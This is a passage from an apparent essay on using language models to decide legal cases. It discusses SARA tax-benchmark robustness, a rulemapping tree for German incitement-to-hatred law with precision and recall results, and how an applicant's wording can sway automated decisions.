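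In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) examined how much success on SARA depends on familiarity. They changed the figures in the rules and the facts, then asked 12 models yes-or-no questions that required calculation. When the models answered directly, their average accuracy fell from 93% to 78%. When the models only translated the facts and a solver applied the rules, average accuracy fell from 94% to 92%.

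Some of the models had probably seen SARA during training. When asked to pick the original text from among close imitations, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% after a correction for guessing. The experiments with judges were older than the models, so the models may have seen those too. Changing the figures also makes a case only slightly new, since an existing rule still fits it. A 15-point loss of accuracy under those conditions is a bad sign for cases that are new in kind, at least where the model does the reasoning itself.

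### One missed element in a hate-speech case

Solvers suit tax law because most of its terms have definite meanings. Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred, is much vaguer. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) tested a method in which a lawyer draws a statute as a tree of yes-or-no questions, a language model answers each question using short legal notes, and fixed logic combines the answers. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group in Berlin, so an independent test would be welcome.

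In the simplified tree that he uses as an illustration, a social media post is punishable only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It incites hatred or calls for violent or arbitrary measures.
- It targets a protected group, a section of the population, or a person because they belong to one.
- It is suited to disturbing the public peace.

One of his examples is a post that calls for ethnic Germans to be wiped out. It meets the first two conditions, but he argues that it fails the third because a majority does not face a realistic threat of exclusion. The tree therefore returns "not punishable", and someone who disagrees can see which answer to dispute.

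The main test used 868 German posts on which two trained lay annotators had agreed. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that were punishable according to the annotators, and *recall* is the share of punishable posts that the system flagged. Von Cossel compared the tree with a bare instruction to say whether a post was punishable under section 130(1):

| Model | Precision with the tree | Recall with the tree | Precision with the bare instruction | Recall with the bare instruction |
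|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 86% | 89% | 35% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 84% | 37% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 48% | 91% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 73% | 14% | 33% | 97% |

With the bare instruction, the models flagged many posts that were offensive but not punishable under this provision. Most systems without the tree also flagged Holocaust denial, which a different subsection covers. Von Cossel calls this "scope drift", and the tree largely prevented it.

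The tree also makes the system fragile because all the conditions must hold, so one wrong "no" clears a punishable post, however clearly it meets the others. If a model correctly recognised each of three conditions 90% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would catch only 73% of punishable posts. GPT-5 mini caught 14%. Its overall accuracy was still 92%, because so few posts were punishable that a system could score well by clearing nearly all posts.

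The system cannot abstain, because the model must answer yes or no to every question. Von Cossel suggests replacing these answers with graded scores in future versions. It would be simpler to have a person review every post that fails exactly one condition. This would catch many of the wrongly cleared posts, but the person would also have to review the post about ethnic Germans and probably many harmless ones.

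The results were weaker when measured against a legal expert's answers. GPT-4o with the tree flagged 13 posts in a sample of 102, and the expert considered 8 of those 13 punishable, a precision of 62%. This figure is very uncertain because only nine posts in the sample were punishable. Von Cossel thinks this sample contained more borderline posts, because the main test had left out every post on which the annotators disagreed. If so, the higher figures from the main test reflect performance on easier posts.

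### How wording can change the result

When people describe their situation in their own words, their wording can affect whether the system handles the case and what it decides. The woman with the grandson on her sofa could write "my grandson often stays over" or "my grandson lives here part of the week". Suppose the system's confidence that she lives alone is 0.92 with the first wording and 0.85 with the second. If the threshold is 0.9, she gets an automatic grant with the first wording, but her file goes to a clerk with the second. In a tree like von Cossel's, a phrase that changes one "yes" to a "no" can reverse the outcome.

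A good lawyer could use this deliberately, describing an unusual case in standard phrases so that a detector lets it through, or stressing an odd detail so that a person reads the file. An applicant without a lawyer would also affect whether a person reads the file by how they described their case, but without knowing it.

The available measurements are fairly reassuring but cover only neutral rewording. Kordjamshidi and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the facts of 172 yes-or-no tax questions that needed no calculation. Average accuracy went from 89% to 88% when the 12 models answered directly, and stayed at 79% with the solver. But a stable average can hide changes in individual cases, since ten right answers could become wrong while ten wrong answers became right. The questions also had clear answers, whereas wording probably matters most in borderline cases.

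The war-crimes experiment offers some further evidence, because a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not sway GPT-4o. But that portrayal was legally irrelevant, whereas a skilled advocate chooses how to describe legally relevant facts, such as whether a grandson "stays" or "lives" somewhere. Researchers could test the effect of such wording by asking lawyers for both sides to describe the same borderline facts, then counting how often the decision, or the choice to refer the case, changed depending on which lawyer wrote the description.
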